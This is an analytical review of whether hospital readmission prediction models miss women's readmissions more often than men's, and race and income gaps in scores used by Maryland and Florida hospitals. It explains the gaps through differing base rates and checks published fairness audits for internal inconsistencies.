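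Women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5% over the period. A hospital that audited this model only once, in 2013, would have measured the model's errors on a group with a smaller proportion of women than it later served. The article's account of drift by sex concentrates on accuracy, specificity and calibration, so it leaves open whether the model continued to miss women more often than men.

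### Similar AUCs and different errors in the Netherlands

The Dutch cohort has nearly equal numbers of women and men. Markus used 44,938 patients from Integrated Primary Care Information, a database of Dutch general-practice records, and trained two models on 75% of them to predict readmission within 30 days of a hospital stay. The inputs were age, sex, common illnesses and drugs. One model was a LASSO logistic regression, which drops weak inputs, and the other used boosted trees.

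Neither model ranked patients especially well, but both ranked women about as well as men. The regression had an AUC of 0.626 for women and 0.616 for men, and the boosted trees had 0.631 and 0.623. The regression's AUC gap is 0.010, but Markus reports 0.018, which matches the difference between the AUCs of two other models, one trained only on women (0.629) and one trained only on men (0.611).

Brier scores are lower (better) for women, at 0.086 against 0.105 for men in the regression, but almost entirely because women are readmitted less often. A model that gave every woman a 9.8% risk and every man a 12.2% risk would score 0.088 for women and 0.107 for men. The regression improves on those scores by only about 0.002 for each sex.

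Markus compared error rates across a range of thresholds. As among the veterans, women had a lower true positive rate and a lower false positive rate than men. The model missed a larger share of women's readmissions and gave false alarms to a smaller share of the women who weren't readmitted. Markus calls the differences large but presents them in a chart without confidence intervals, so their size is hard to compare with the 14-point difference among the veterans. The quarter of the data used for testing should contain about 555 readmissions among women, roughly three times as many as in the veterans' test set.

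Markus also tested whether separate models for women and men would be fairer, but the gaps in error rates grew, and the AUCs changed by 0.004 or less. This makes sense if the gaps come from different readmission rates. A model trained only on women fits their lower rate, and nothing in its training raises their scores towards the men's.

The boosted trees had more equal false positive rates than the regression, although their AUCs were almost the same. An auditor who chose between the two models by AUC alone would have missed this difference.

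### Two different results from one Boston hospital

MIMIC-IV is a database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 2008 to 2019. It is often used in readmission studies because researchers can get access by completing training and signing an agreement.

In *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, Adisa (2026) used 415,231 adult admissions, 18% of which were followed by an unplanned readmission. Adisa trained three models on 26 inputs, including earlier admissions, diagnoses, length of stay and number of drugs, but no blood tests. The fairness audit covers only one of them, a boosted-tree model called LightGBM, on a test set of 62,285 admissions. Another model had the highest AUC, and the audit doesn't show how that model performs for women and men.

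Like Davis and colleagues, Adisa used the threshold with the best combination of sensitivity and specificity. For Adisa, this was a score of 0.2285.

| Measure | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions in test set | 33,693 | 28,592 | |
| AUC | 0.689 | 0.690 | −0.001 |
| FNR | 38.5% | 39.1% | −0.6 |
| PPV | 29.1% | 28.0% | +1.1 |

Adisa gives no intervals for the sex gaps. If women and men were readmitted at the same rate and admissions are independent, the 95% interval for the FNR gap is about −2.4 to +1.2 percentage points, which excludes any gap close to the veterans' gap.

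The model passed Adisa's fairness test for all 16 groups by race, age, sex and insurance. The test allowed an AUC gap of up to 0.05 and an FNR gap of up to 10 points. Adisa chose these limits, and the second is generous. At the average readmission rate, about 6,000 women in the test set would have been readmitted. If the FNR were 10 points higher for women than for men, the model would miss about 600 more of these women than it would at the men's rate. The choice of limit hardly matters for women and men, because their gap of 0.6 points would pass any sensible test.

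Adisa also doesn't report readmission rates or false positive rates by sex, which is a more serious omission. Adisa planned to correct the model for equalized odds if it failed the test, but the test didn't include false positive rates.

The missing numbers can be estimated. Two groups with the same AUC and false negative rate will usually have similar false positive rates. The model's overall false positive rate was about 34%. If that rate applied to both sexes, the reported PPVs imply that about 18.4% of women and 17.7% of men were readmitted. These estimates could be wrong if the model's accuracy at high and low scores differs between women and men. Anyone with access to the database could check them by counting the readmitted patients of each sex.

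In *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) had already audited readmission models on MIMIC-IV, but only for adults who had been in intensive care and had stayed in hospital for at least three days. The cohort had 54,380 admissions, and about 44% of the patients were women. Within 30 days, 6% of the cohort had an unplanned readmission. The model, again boosted trees, used test results, illnesses, severity scores and the text of discharge notes.

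Yang and colleagues found higher false positive rates for women than for men, and also for older patients and Black patients. The overall false positive rate was 35%. They show the rates by sex in a chart and do not report how many readmissions the model missed for each sex.

That result runs against the pattern among the veterans and the Dutch patients, where women had fewer false alarms. Without the false negative rates, the study can't show whether the model worked less well for women. If it also missed a smaller share of women than men, it was scoring women higher and flagging more of them, but if it missed an equal or larger share, it was doing a worse job for them.

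Yang and colleagues treat a high false positive rate as a sign that a group is not getting the right diagnosis or treatment. For a readmission programme, this seems too pessimistic, since a patient flagged by mistake gets extra support.

The threshold also makes their audit less useful to a hospital. They flagged patients with a score of at least 0.5, a cutoff they describe as chosen for demonstration. The model flagged about 37% of patients, but only 6% came back, so a score of 0.5 did not mean a 50% risk. The average difference between predicted and actual risk was 39 percentage points.

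When Yang and colleagues added data about patients' neighbourhoods to the model, the overall false positive rate fell from 35% to 27%, but sensitivity also fell, from 65% to 57%, and the AUC barely changed (0.70 to 0.71). Both rates probably fell mostly because fewer patients had scores above 0.5. A hospital could have achieved much the same result by raising the threshold on the original model.

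### How much do readmission rates explain?

With a few assumptions, we can estimate the FNR gap that different readmission rates should produce in a well-calibrated model with one threshold, and compare it with the gap the auditors found.

Suppose that, within each sex, the log-odds of predicted risk follow a bell curve for patients who come back and another bell curve of the same width for those who don't. The AUC determines how far apart the two curves are. If d is that distance in standard deviations, p is the group's readmission rate and t is the threshold, then:

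sensitivity = Φ(d/2 + (logit p − logit t)/d)

FPR = Φ(−d/2 + (logit p − logit t)/d)

Logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d of about 1.0.

For women in the veterans' study, logit p is −2.63 and logit t is −2.34, a difference of −0.30 after rounding. The formula therefore predicts a sensitivity of Φ(0.5 − 0.30), or 58%. For men the difference is +0.08, and the predicted sensitivity is 72%. The predicted gap of 14 points is almost exactly what Davis and colleagues found. The formula also predicts a false positive rate 13 points lower for women, and the actual gap was 11 points.

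The calculation is too simple to expect such a close match, especially since the readmission rates by sex are reconstructed and the study's interval is wide. Still, the match means that the gap among veterans can be explained without assuming a faulty model. Davis and colleagues note that some gaps of this kind are to be expected.

*Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* (Alkayali, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers a fourth cohort, of 617,841 discharges from the 19 hospitals of the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system. The readmission rate, calculated from the article's counts, was 14.9% for women and 17.8% for men. The model used 277 inputs and reached an AUC of 0.80, well above the usual range for general hospital patients. The article doesn't report error rates by sex, but they can be estimated with the formula.

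The table uses the study's own threshold for the veterans and the average readmission rate for the others. The average rate is a natural choice because, in a well-calibrated model, the threshold with the best combination of sensitivity and specificity always equals the average risk. The Boston row is for Adisa's model and uses the estimated readmission rates.

| Cohort | Readmitted: women, men | AUC | Threshold | Expected FNR gap | Reported FNR gap |
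|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US veterans | 6.7%, 9.5% | 0.76 | 8.8% | +14 | +14 |
| Netherlands | 9.8%, 12.2% | 0.63 | 11.0% | +20 | Higher for women, shown in a chart |
| Mayo Clinic | 14.9%, 17.8% | 0.80 | 16.3% | +6 | Not reported |
| Boston | 18.4%, 17.7% | 0.69 | 18.1% | −2 | −1 |

Readmission rates in the Dutch row differ by only 2.4 points, less than at the Mayo Clinic, but the expected gap is more than three times as large because the Dutch model is weaker. A model that barely separates high-risk from low-risk patients gives most of them scores close to the average. A small difference between women's and men's average risk then moves many women from just above the threshold to just below it. The formula captures this effect by dividing by d, which is 0.47 for the Dutch model and 1.17 for the Mayo Clinic's.

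Most readmission models are weak predictors, so even a small difference between women's and men's readmission rates can produce a large gap in missed cases. Better predictions would shrink the gap without any special adjustment for women.

It also explains why comparing AUCs doesn't reveal the problem. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) point out in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* that a group's AUC compares its members only with one another. A hospital with one threshold ranks everyone together, so it also matters whether a woman who will return scores higher than a man who won't. In the hypothetical hospital where every patient has a risk of either 5% or 25%, the AUCs for women and men are almost equal. But counting ties as half, a woman who will return scores higher than a man who won't 60% of the time, while a man who will return scores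 higher than a woman who won't 80% of the time. None of the readmission audits reports this comparison.

Readmission rates don't fully explain the errors, though. Markus ran the same audit on a model that predicts dementia over five years, and the pattern reversed. Women in the data had a slightly lower rate of dementia than men (2.1% against 2.5%) but higher true and false positive rates. A lower base rate should have lowered both. Perhaps the model overestimated women's risk, or perhaps risk varied more among women, putting more of them above the thresholds. We can't tell which from the published results.

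### Other cohorts and other outcomes

Evidence from models that predict outcomes other than readmission mostly fits the same pattern. In *Evaluating gender bias in ML-based clinical risk prediction models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested models for several clinical uses at several hospitals. Women generally had the predicted outcomes less often, and the models consistently missed a larger share of cases among women. The models also tended to perform worse overall for women, unlike in the Dutch readmission study, so the difference in base rates may not fully explain the missed cases.

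The same researchers found no significant sex difference in clinical utility, which they measured with decision curves. These curves count the patients a model correctly flags and subtract a penalty for false alarms. The penalty depends on the risk threshold for flagging a patient. At a 20% threshold, for example, one correct flag offsets four false alarms. This is some reassurance that the models were useful for both sexes, but a model can be equally useful for women and men overall and still miss a larger share of the women who need help.

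Medicare penalises hospitals for heart failure readmissions, so it is useful to know how well these models work for women with the condition. In *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 6,207 patients at University of Florida Health, 43% of them women. They predicted readmission for heart failure or death within six months, and used the FNR as their main measure of fairness.

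They compared FNRs by sex, race and ethnicity, and age, but singled out only disparities by race and ethnicity. Among patients whose hearts pump normally but fill poorly, the FNR for Black patients was 0.78 times that for white patients. Among those whose hearts pump weakly, the FNR for Hispanic patients was 1.22 times that for white patients.

This is weak evidence that the models treat women and men alike. The first group had only 1,417 patients, of whom about 280 were in the test set, and fewer still were women who died or were readmitted. An audit this small could easily miss a gap as large as the one among the veterans. The outcome also combines death with readmission over six months, so a gap in one could offset a gap in the other.

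### The effect of who is included and where the threshold is

Researchers can get different readmission rates from the same hospital's data. All three teams that used MIMIC-IV measured readmission within 30 days, but the rate was 18.0% in Adisa's study, 15.3% in Alkayali and colleagues' and 6% in Yang and colleagues'. Adisa excluded stays of less than a day and patients who died in hospital. Alkayali and colleagues looked at the first readmission and treated death as a competing event. Yang and colleagues kept only intensive-care patients with longer stays and counted only unplanned returns.

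Each of these choices can change the mix of women and men as well as the overall rate. Women made up 54% of Adisa's test admissions but 44% of the patients in Yang and colleagues' intensive-care audit. That audit therefore does not contradict Adisa's result, even though both used the same hospital's records. The women in intensive care may have been older or sicker than the men there, while the opposite may have been true in the hospital as a whole. Neither paper reports the figures needed to check this.

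The usual way to deal with this is to compare women and men who are alike in other respects. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* did so for chest X-rays, comparing women and men within the same hospital, and then also within the same age band and type of X-ray view. The sex gap in false positive rates remained significant in 101 to 107 of the 117 models, depending on which of these factors were held constant, so age and type of view explained little of it. Gaps in sensitivity were significant in only 28 to 43 models.

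Pfohl and colleagues, in their 2025 work on comparing groups, recommend reweighting patients for the same purpose. None of the four readmission audits did either. Davis and colleagues, for example, compared all women who had surgery with all men who did, whatever their age or operation. They measured the gap a hospital would see, but that gap can't show whether a woman and a man having the same operation would get equally good predictions.

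The threshold matters as well. In the veterans' cohort, the formula gives the following FNRs:

| Threshold | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 4% | +5 |
| 8.8% | 42% | 28% | +14 |
| 20% | 77% | 64% | +13 |
| 40% | 96% | 91% | +5 |

The gap between women's and men's miss rates, in percentage points, is largest at intermediate thresholds, such as the one Davis and colleagues used. It shrinks at very low thresholds, where the hospital flags nearly everyone and misses few patients of either sex, and at very high ones, where it flags hardly anyone and misses nearly all the women and men who come back. A hospital that can follow up only its very highest-risk patients might therefore report a gap of 5 points and appear much fairer, although it would miss 96% of the women who come back.

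The way Davis and colleagues chose the threshold also favoured men, though unintentionally. They chose the threshold that gave the best result across all patients, and because 92% of the operations in the 2013 data were on men, it was close to the best threshold for men. The best threshold for women alone would have been nearer to their average risk of 6.7%.

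## Do the gaps reported from small public datasets hold up?

The reported gaps mostly do not hold up. One audit of intensive-care records reported that a model missed readmitted women 1.7 times as often as readmitted men, but the printed error rates contradict the description of the data. An audit of a public file of diabetes patients reported high accuracy and nearly equal errors for the two sexes. More careful work on the same file also finds little difference between women and men, but much lower accuracy. Readers can find most of these problems from the published tables alone.

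### An intensive-care audit that contradicts itself

*Auditing ICU Readmission Rates in an Clinical Database* (Raza, 2023) used intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, which preceded MIMIC-IV and covers the same Boston hospital. Raza included adults' first intensive-care stays, except those of patients who died in hospital or moved between units. The roughly 6,500 cases were "split evenly" between patients readmitted within 30 days and patients who were not. Raza trained four models on 70% of the cases, tested them on the rest, and audited the one with the best scores, a small neural network.

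| | Women | Men | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 25% | 35% | 0.71 |
| FPR | 22% | 32% | 0.69 |
| FNR | 12% | 7% | 1.71 |

The FNR ratio is far outside the 80% to 125% range that Raza used to test fairness. But the two FNRs differ by only 5 percentage points, compared with 14 among the US veterans, and the ratio of the two sensitivities (88% and 93%) is 0.95, which would pass the same test.

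The three rates also determine how many patients were readmitted. If none of the women had been readmitted, every flag would be a false alarm, and the model would flag 22% of them. If all of them had been readmitted, it would flag 88%. It flagged 25%, which is 3 points into a range of 66 points, so about 3/66 of the women, or 4.5%, were readmitted. In general:

base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

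For men, the result is 3/61, or 4.9%. Because the printed rates are rounded, the true figures could be from 3% to 6% for women and from 3% to 7% for men, but they can't be close to 50%. If half the patients had been readmitted, the model would have flagged 55% of the women and over 60% of the men.

A misprint in one row can't explain this, because Raza reports these three rates for 14 groups, divided by insurance, sex, ethnicity and language, and they imply a readmission rate between 2% and 7% in every group. Perhaps Raza balanced the training data but audited the model on patients with a natural mix of outcomes, close to the 6% readmitted in Yang and colleagues' intensive-care cohort, though Raza's paper doesn't describe doing this.

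The difference matters because it changes how many patients the gap is based on. Thirty per cent of 6,500 cases is about 840 women and 1,110 men. At the implied rates, about 38 of these women and 55 of these men were readmitted, and the model missed about five women and four men. The 95% interval for the FNR gap would run from about −7 to +17 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If half the patients had been readmitted, the model would have missed about 50 women and 39 men, and the interval would run from about +1 to +9 points.

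The overall scores don't fit either. Raza reports a recall (sensitivity) of 0.81 for the whole test set, but the overall figure has to lie between the women's 0.88 and the men's 0.93. The reported precision (PPV) is 0.87, but the error rates would give a PPV of about 0.14 if 5% of patients were readmitted and 0.77 if half were.

The error rates are also suspiciously low. Under the bell-curve assumption that reproduced the veterans' gap, they correspond to an AUC of about 0.92 for both women and men. The models that Adisa and Yang and colleagues built on MIMIC-IV reached about 0.70. It is more likely that some of the inputs revealed the outcome, or that the printed rates are wrong, than that the predictions improved this much.

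Raza's text reverses two results. Raza describes the women's higher FNR as making them "almost twice as likely to be mistakenly labeled as positive", but a false negative is a patient mistakenly labeled as negative. Raza also writes that women had a higher FPR than men, although the table gives 22% for women and 32% for men. In the table, women had fewer false alarms and more missed readmissions, as they did among the veterans and the Dutch patients.

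Different readmission rates for men and women might explain that pattern here too. In a well-calibrated model with these error rates, the men's odds of readmission would have to be about 1.8 times the women's, as they would be if 6.1% of men and 3.5% of women were readmitted. The rounded figures in the table are consistent with such a difference, but Raza doesn't report readmission rates by sex.

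### One diabetes file, several readmission rates

The other widely used dataset, Diabetes 130-US Hospitals, covers 101,766 stays by 71,518 patients with diabetes at 130 US hospitals from 1999 to 2008. Researchers made it public in 2014. They had extracted it from a clinical database to study whether a blood-sugar test called HbA1c was associated with early readmission, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Women account for 53.8% of the stays (Patro, Subhadarsani and Badam, *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction*, 2026). The dataset doesn't identify the hospitals, so an auditor can't check whether a gap comes from a few of them.

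The outcome column has three values: readmitted within 30 days (11,357 stays), readmitted later (35,545), and no recorded readmission (54,864). Researchers can get very different readmission rates from this file, depending on which rows they keep and what they count as a readmission.

| Rows kept | Outcome counted | Number of stays | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Return within 30 days | 101,766 | 11.2% |
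| All except stays ending in death or hospice | Return within 30 days | 99,343 | 11.4% |
| About one stay per patient | Return within 30 days | 71,515 | 8.8% |
| All | Return at any time | 101,766 | 46.1% |
| Only stays followed by a return, with complete data | Return within 30 days | 45,715 | 24.2% |

The second row is the most sensible choice for a 30-day model because patients who died can't return and hospice patients aren't expected to. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) used this version and reached an AUC of 0.66.

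Repeat stays can also make a model look better than it is. If a researcher splits the data by stay instead of by patient, the same person can appear in both the training data and the test data. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) found that 46% of the 19,938 stays in a test set belonged to patients with more than one stay in that set.

### An audit in which every patient came back

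Al-Zanbouri, Sharma and Raza (2024), in *Equity in Healthcare*, set out to predict readmission within 30 days and checked four models for differences by sex, race and age. They used the version in the last row of the table, removing the 54,864 stays with no recorded readmission and the rows with missing data. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) had taken the same steps and arrived at the same 45,715 records. Both seem to have treated "no record of readmission" as missing data, although it is the most common outcome.

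The models therefore had the different task of distinguishing patients who returned within 30 days from those who returned later. A hospital can't use such a model at discharge, because the hospital doesn't yet know which patients will return.

In this version of the data, about 24% of both women and men were readmitted within 30 days. The reported error rates of the best model, a boosted-tree model, imply a readmission rate about twice as high.

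| | Flag rate | FPR | FNR | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 37% | 5% | 32% | 50.8% |
| Men | 37% | 5% | 30% | 49.2% |

Two other columns lead to the same result. Of the flagged women, 93% were early returners, as were 25% of the unflagged women, so early returners make up 0.37 × 0.93 + 0.63 × 0.25, or 50%, of all the women. The other three models also have implied rates of 49% to 51% for each sex. None of the natural rates in the file is that close to half, including the 46% for a return at any time. Most likely, someone rebalanced the data, including the part used for the audit. Al-Zanbouri and colleagues don't mention rebalancing.

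The results by age suggest the same thing. For the boosted trees, the same calculation gives an early-return rate of 27% for patients under 40, 44% for those aged 40 to 59, 69% for those aged 60 to 79 and 39% for those over 80. In Zhang and Chu's test data, the rates for these age groups are all between 10% and 13%. Some rebalancing methods create artificial patients by blending the records of real ones. This could explain the high rate at ages 60 to 79, since blending a younger and an older patient gives an age in between. It could also explain why the model did so well, because artificial records can be easy to recognise.

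A hospital would see a much lower PPV than 93%. Suppose the model had the same error rates for 1,000 women, of whom 110 will return within 30 days. It would correctly flag 75 of the 110 and wrongly flag 45 of the other 890, so its PPV would be 75 out of 120, or 63%.

Even 63% is far too high, because the error rates themselves don't hold for ordinary patients. Patro and colleagues kept all 101,766 stays and split them by patient. One version of their model had a sensitivity of 67%, close to the 68% for women in the 2024 audit, but it wrongly flagged 48% of the patients who were not readmitted, instead of 5%. Its PPV was 14%.

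The headline scores in the 2024 audit also conflict with each other and with its table by sex. For the boosted trees, Al-Zanbouri and colleagues report a recall of 0.998, but the table implies 0.68 for women and 0.70 for men. They report an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.843, but the printed precision of 0.815 and recall of 0.998 would give 0.90. The reported 0.843 matches the F1 for the opposite outcome, patients who did *not* return within 30 days. The same is true of the other three models, to within 0.005. For patients who did return within 30 days, the boosted trees' F1 would be about 0.79, on data where half the patients returned that early.

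Some of the conclusions about women and men are also not supported by the results. Al-Zanbouri and colleagues warn that the weakest model, naive Bayes, may be missing important information about women because its FNR for them is 40%, but its FNR for men is higher, at 42%. They also choose the best model for each group by the highest flag rate, and by that measure a model that flagged every patient would always rank first.

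### Is there a sex gap in the diabetes data?

Taken at face value, the 2024 audit shows almost no gap between women and men. The women's FNR is 2 points higher than the men's in two models, 2 points lower in a third and equal in the fourth. This is weak evidence because the audit used the wrong patients, but Zhang and Chu's better-designed audit supports a similar conclusion.

The study tested whether the way a computer rounds numbers can change the result of a fairness audit, with the diabetes file as one of four test cases. It compared patients who returned within 30 days with everyone else, kept all of each patient's stays on the same side of the train-test split, and flagged the top 10% of predicted risks. The models had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.68, which is typical for readmission prediction.

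| Model | AUC | Equalized-odds gap by sex | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.7 points | 0.3 to 5.8 |
| Neural network | 0.63 | 1.5 points | 0.7 to 4.8 |
| Boosted trees | 0.68 | 1.1 points | 0.3 to 6.5 |

Gaps this small are expected given the base rates. In the test data, 11.5% of women's stays and 11.7% of men's were followed by a readmission within 30 days. With rates this close, a well-calibrated model should miss readmissions among women only about 1 percentage point more often than among men at this threshold. The intervals are still wide enough to include a gap of 5 or 6 points, even with 1,225 readmissions among women in the test data.

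Zhang and Chu also give a reason to be wary of small gaps from a single trained model. They retrained the neural network on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that sets its starting point. The retrained model made a different decision for 8% of the diabetes stays, which is a lot for a model that flags only about 10% of them. Across all four test cases, which included comparisons by race and age as well as sex, changing the seed moved gaps by up to 5.9 points.

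The tidymodels tutorial *Fair prediction of hospital readmission* is the most careful one on this file, but it demonstrates a set of statistical software packages and compares racial groups, not women and men. It keeps patients with no recorded readmission and correctly reports a readmission rate of 8.8% across 71,515 stays. That is close to one stay per patient, so patients who keep coming back count only once, which probably explains why the rate is below 11%.

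The final model in the tutorial has an AUC of 0.60 and gaps of exactly zero on all three fairness measures. Its accuracy is 91.16%, the same as that of a model that flags nobody, and it almost certainly flagged nobody. Its FNR would then be 100% for every group, which satisfies equalized odds but helps no patients. The problem is probably the threshold. Software usually flags a patient when the predicted risk exceeds 50%, and few patients have a risk that high when fewer than one in ten return. tidymodels points out the accuracy figure and suggests checking sensitivity next, but still describes the model as near-fair.

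### Checks a reader can run

Researchers continue to use the diabetes file for fairness work, including attempts to reduce disparities such as *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting, Diagnosing, and Mitigating Health Disparities* (2022). A reader with a calculator can test most published audits of this kind:

- Work out each group's base rate from its flag rate, FPR and FNR, and compare it with the rate the authors give. If they report the PPV instead of flag rates, rearrange Chouldechova's equation: p/(1 − p) = PPV/(1 − PPV) × FPR/(1 − FNR).
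- Make sure that the overall sensitivity lies between the women's and the men's, and that the F1 score lies between precision and recall.
- Compare the accuracy with that of a model that flags nobody. Treat a gap of exactly zero as a warning.
- Turn the FNRs into numbers of missed women and missed men.
- Look up the original dataset and compare its years, columns and number of rows with those in the audit.
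- Take the direction of a gap from the table, not from the text.

Looking up the dataset is sometimes enough to show whether a reported gap holds up. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that a model's sensitivity differed by only 0.9 points between women and men on "hospital readmission data". The paper dates those data to 1994 and lists eight attributes, including smoking history, whereas the 130-hospital file starts in 1999 and has 50 attributes. The eight attributes look more like those of a popular dataset for predicting who has diabetes. If that is the dataset used, the result is not about readmission.

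Rounding can move the base-rate formula's answer by several points when the flag rate and the FPR are both small. The formula also becomes unreliable when FNR and FPR add up to nearly 100%, because the model is then flagging readmitted patients and other patients at almost the same rate. The free software *mlscorecheck* (2023) handles rounding systematically by checking whether any combination of correct and incorrect predictions could have produced the printed scores on a test set of the given size. A failed test proves that there is an inconsistency, but *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) explains that the mistake may be in either the scores or the assumed design of the experiment.

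An audit's figures can also be consistent with each other but wrong about the data. In *Towards Extended Reality Intelligence for Monitoring and Predicting Patient Readmission Risks*, Sanchez, Tran and Chheang (2026) trained a model on the diabetes file and reported a 30-day readmission rate of about 5%. That fits their precision of 0.09, recall of 0.59 and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 0.65, which imply a rate of 4% to 5%. But the rate in the original file is 11%, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other readmissions.

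## What have audits of the scores hospitals use found, and do hospitals run such audits?

The largest audit in this report of scores hospitals already use compared patients by race and income, not sex. Across 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida, the scores missed a larger share of readmissions among White and higher-income patients and raised more false alarms among Black and low-income patients. Different readmission rates can explain most of the gap between Black and White patients, as they can for women and men among the US veterans.

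Most hospitals that use predictive models say they test at least some of them for bias, but the national survey does not show how many compare women with men. Federal law bans discrimination through such tools but does not specify which error rates hospitals should check. From 28 December 2026, software developers will no longer have to tell hospitals how they built and tested a model.

### LACE, HOSPITAL and the Medicare measure in two states

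Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, used state databases that hold more than 97% of eligible hospital discharges. They studied adults discharged between 2016 and 2019 and counted unplanned readmissions within 30 days. The databases track patients across hospitals, so readmissions to a different hospital in the same state also counted.

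Wang and colleagues tested three scores. They applied LACE as hospitals do, with a threshold of 10 points. They dropped haemoglobin and sodium from the HOSPITAL score because the databases contain no blood results, and lowered its threshold from 7 points to 5. The third score came from CMS's hospital-wide readmission measure, which uses age and more than 100 other variables. Insurers and CMS mostly use this measure to compare hospitals or set budgets, so they removed the part that reflects the hospital and kept the patient's own risk. They tested this score only on general medical patients, leaving out surgical, heart, lung and neurology cases.

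They ran the Medicare measure first with its published weights, then with weights refitted to half of each state's medical patients and tested on the other half. Both times they chose the threshold with the best combination of sensitivity and specificity.

| Score | State | AUC | FNR: White, Black | FPR: White, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | Maryland | 0.68 | 72%, 63% | 11%, 16% |
| LACE | Florida | 0.68 | 71%, 60% | 12%, 18% |
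| HOSPITAL, modified | Maryland | 0.65 | 75%, 69% | 10%, 12% |
| HOSPITAL, modified | Florida | 0.66 | 71%, 59% | 12%, 14% |
| Medicare, published weights | Maryland | 0.66 | 34%, 24% | 43%, 54% |
| Medicare, published weights | Florida | 0.65 | 47%, 28% | 34%, 47% |
| Medicare, refitted | Maryland | 0.74 | 31%, 26% | 31%, 35% |
| Medicare, refitted | Florida | 0.69 | 41%, 28% | 30%, 38% |

The gaps by race run in the same direction in every row, and so do the gaps by income, though every FNR gap is smaller by income than by race. Wang and colleagues counted patients as low-income if they lived in the poorest quarter of their state's zip codes. These patients' FNR was 3 to 7 percentage points lower than everyone else's, and their FPR was 2 to 6 points higher.

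The LACE and HOSPITAL scores missed about seven in ten readmissions. The Medicare measure missed far fewer, mainly because it flagged far more patients. With its published weights, it flagged about half of Maryland's medical patients, which is too many to be much use to a hospital that can send a nurse to only one patient in five.

### Readmission rates again explain most of the gap

The scores missed a larger share of readmissions among White and higher-income patients, who were less sick and came back less often. Wang and colleagues had not expected this, but lower readmission rates would produce this pattern when all patients are held to the same threshold. In Maryland, 111 of every 1,000 discharges of White patients led to a readmission, and LACE missed 80 of them. Among Black patients, 128 of every 1,000 discharges did, and LACE also missed 80. The number of missed readmissions per 1,000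 discharges was therefore the same for both groups, as it was for the women and men among the veterans.

The bell-curve formula that reproduced the veterans' gap can test this explanation. The calculation below uses each score's AUC and its FNR for White patients to estimate what the FNR for Black patients would be if only their readmission rate differed. Readmission rates were 11.1% for White and 12.8% for Black patients in Maryland, and 13.9% and 17.1% in Florida. These rates cover all discharges, so they are only approximate for the Medicare measure.

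| White FNR minus Black FNR, in points | Maryland: reported | Maryland: expected | Florida: reported | Florida: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 10 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| HOSPITAL, modified | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Medicare, published weights | 10 | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| Medicare, refitted | 5 | 6 | 13 | 13 |

The reported gaps are all within 4 points of the expected ones. The largest mismatches are for HOSPITAL, where the gap is smaller than expected, and they suggest a different problem. Judging by the published rates, 38% of the Black patients HOSPITAL flagged in Florida were readmitted, compared with 29% of the White patients. Among unflagged patients, the figures were about 12% and 11%. The difference among flagged patients could be partly because Black patients scored further above the threshold, but the score seems to have underestimated their risk.

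A hospital could close the gap in false negative rates by flagging fewer Black patients or more White patients, but in Florida this would move support away from people whose risk the score may already understate.

The databases also recorded sex. Women accounted for about 59% of the Maryland discharges and 56% of the Florida ones, so Wang and colleagues could have compared millions of stays by women and by men. An auditor making that comparison would have to account for childbirth stays, which the study did not exclude and which would probably lower women's readmission rate.

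The formula gives a rough idea of what such an audit might find. Suppose a hospital used LACE with an AUC of 0.68, and the score missed 68% of men's readmissions. If women and men were readmitted at the rates seen at the Mayo Clinic (14.9% and 17.8%), the formula projects that LACE would miss about 78% of women's readmissions, a gap of about 10 points. Real results could differ if a score's inputs predict readmission less well for one sex.

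### Refitting to local data

Refitting the Medicare measure raised its AUC from 0.66 to 0.74 in Maryland and from 0.65 to 0.69 in Florida. The gap in false negative rates between White and Black patients fell from 10 points to 5 in Maryland and from 18 to 13 in Florida, and the gap in their false positive rates fell from 11 points to 4 in Maryland and from 13 to 8 in Florida. The gap in false negative rates between income groups fell from 6 points to 3 in Maryland and from 6 to 5 in Florida.

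Wang and colleagues conclude that retraining on local data reduces bias as well as improving accuracy. The formula supports this and suggests that bias falls because a higher AUC shrinks a gap that comes from differences in readmission rates. By the formula, this effect accounts for about 3 of the 5 points by which the FNR gap fell in Maryland and 4 of the 5 in Florida. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on correcting anything specific to Black patients. A higher AUC should also shrink the gap between women and men, as long as that gap comes from readmission rates too.

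A single hospital may not be able to reproduce this result, because the refitted weights for Maryland came from about 357,000 discharges across the state, far more than most hospitals have.

### Differences between hospitals

Statewide averages can hide differences between hospitals. When Wang and colleagues plotted each hospital separately, most Maryland hospitals showed the usual pattern for LACE and the unrefitted Medicare measure, with more missed cases among White patients and more false alarms among Black patients. Florida's hospitals varied more, and more of them had very large gaps between the two groups. Some of this variation must be due to chance, because small hospitals have few readmissions in each group.

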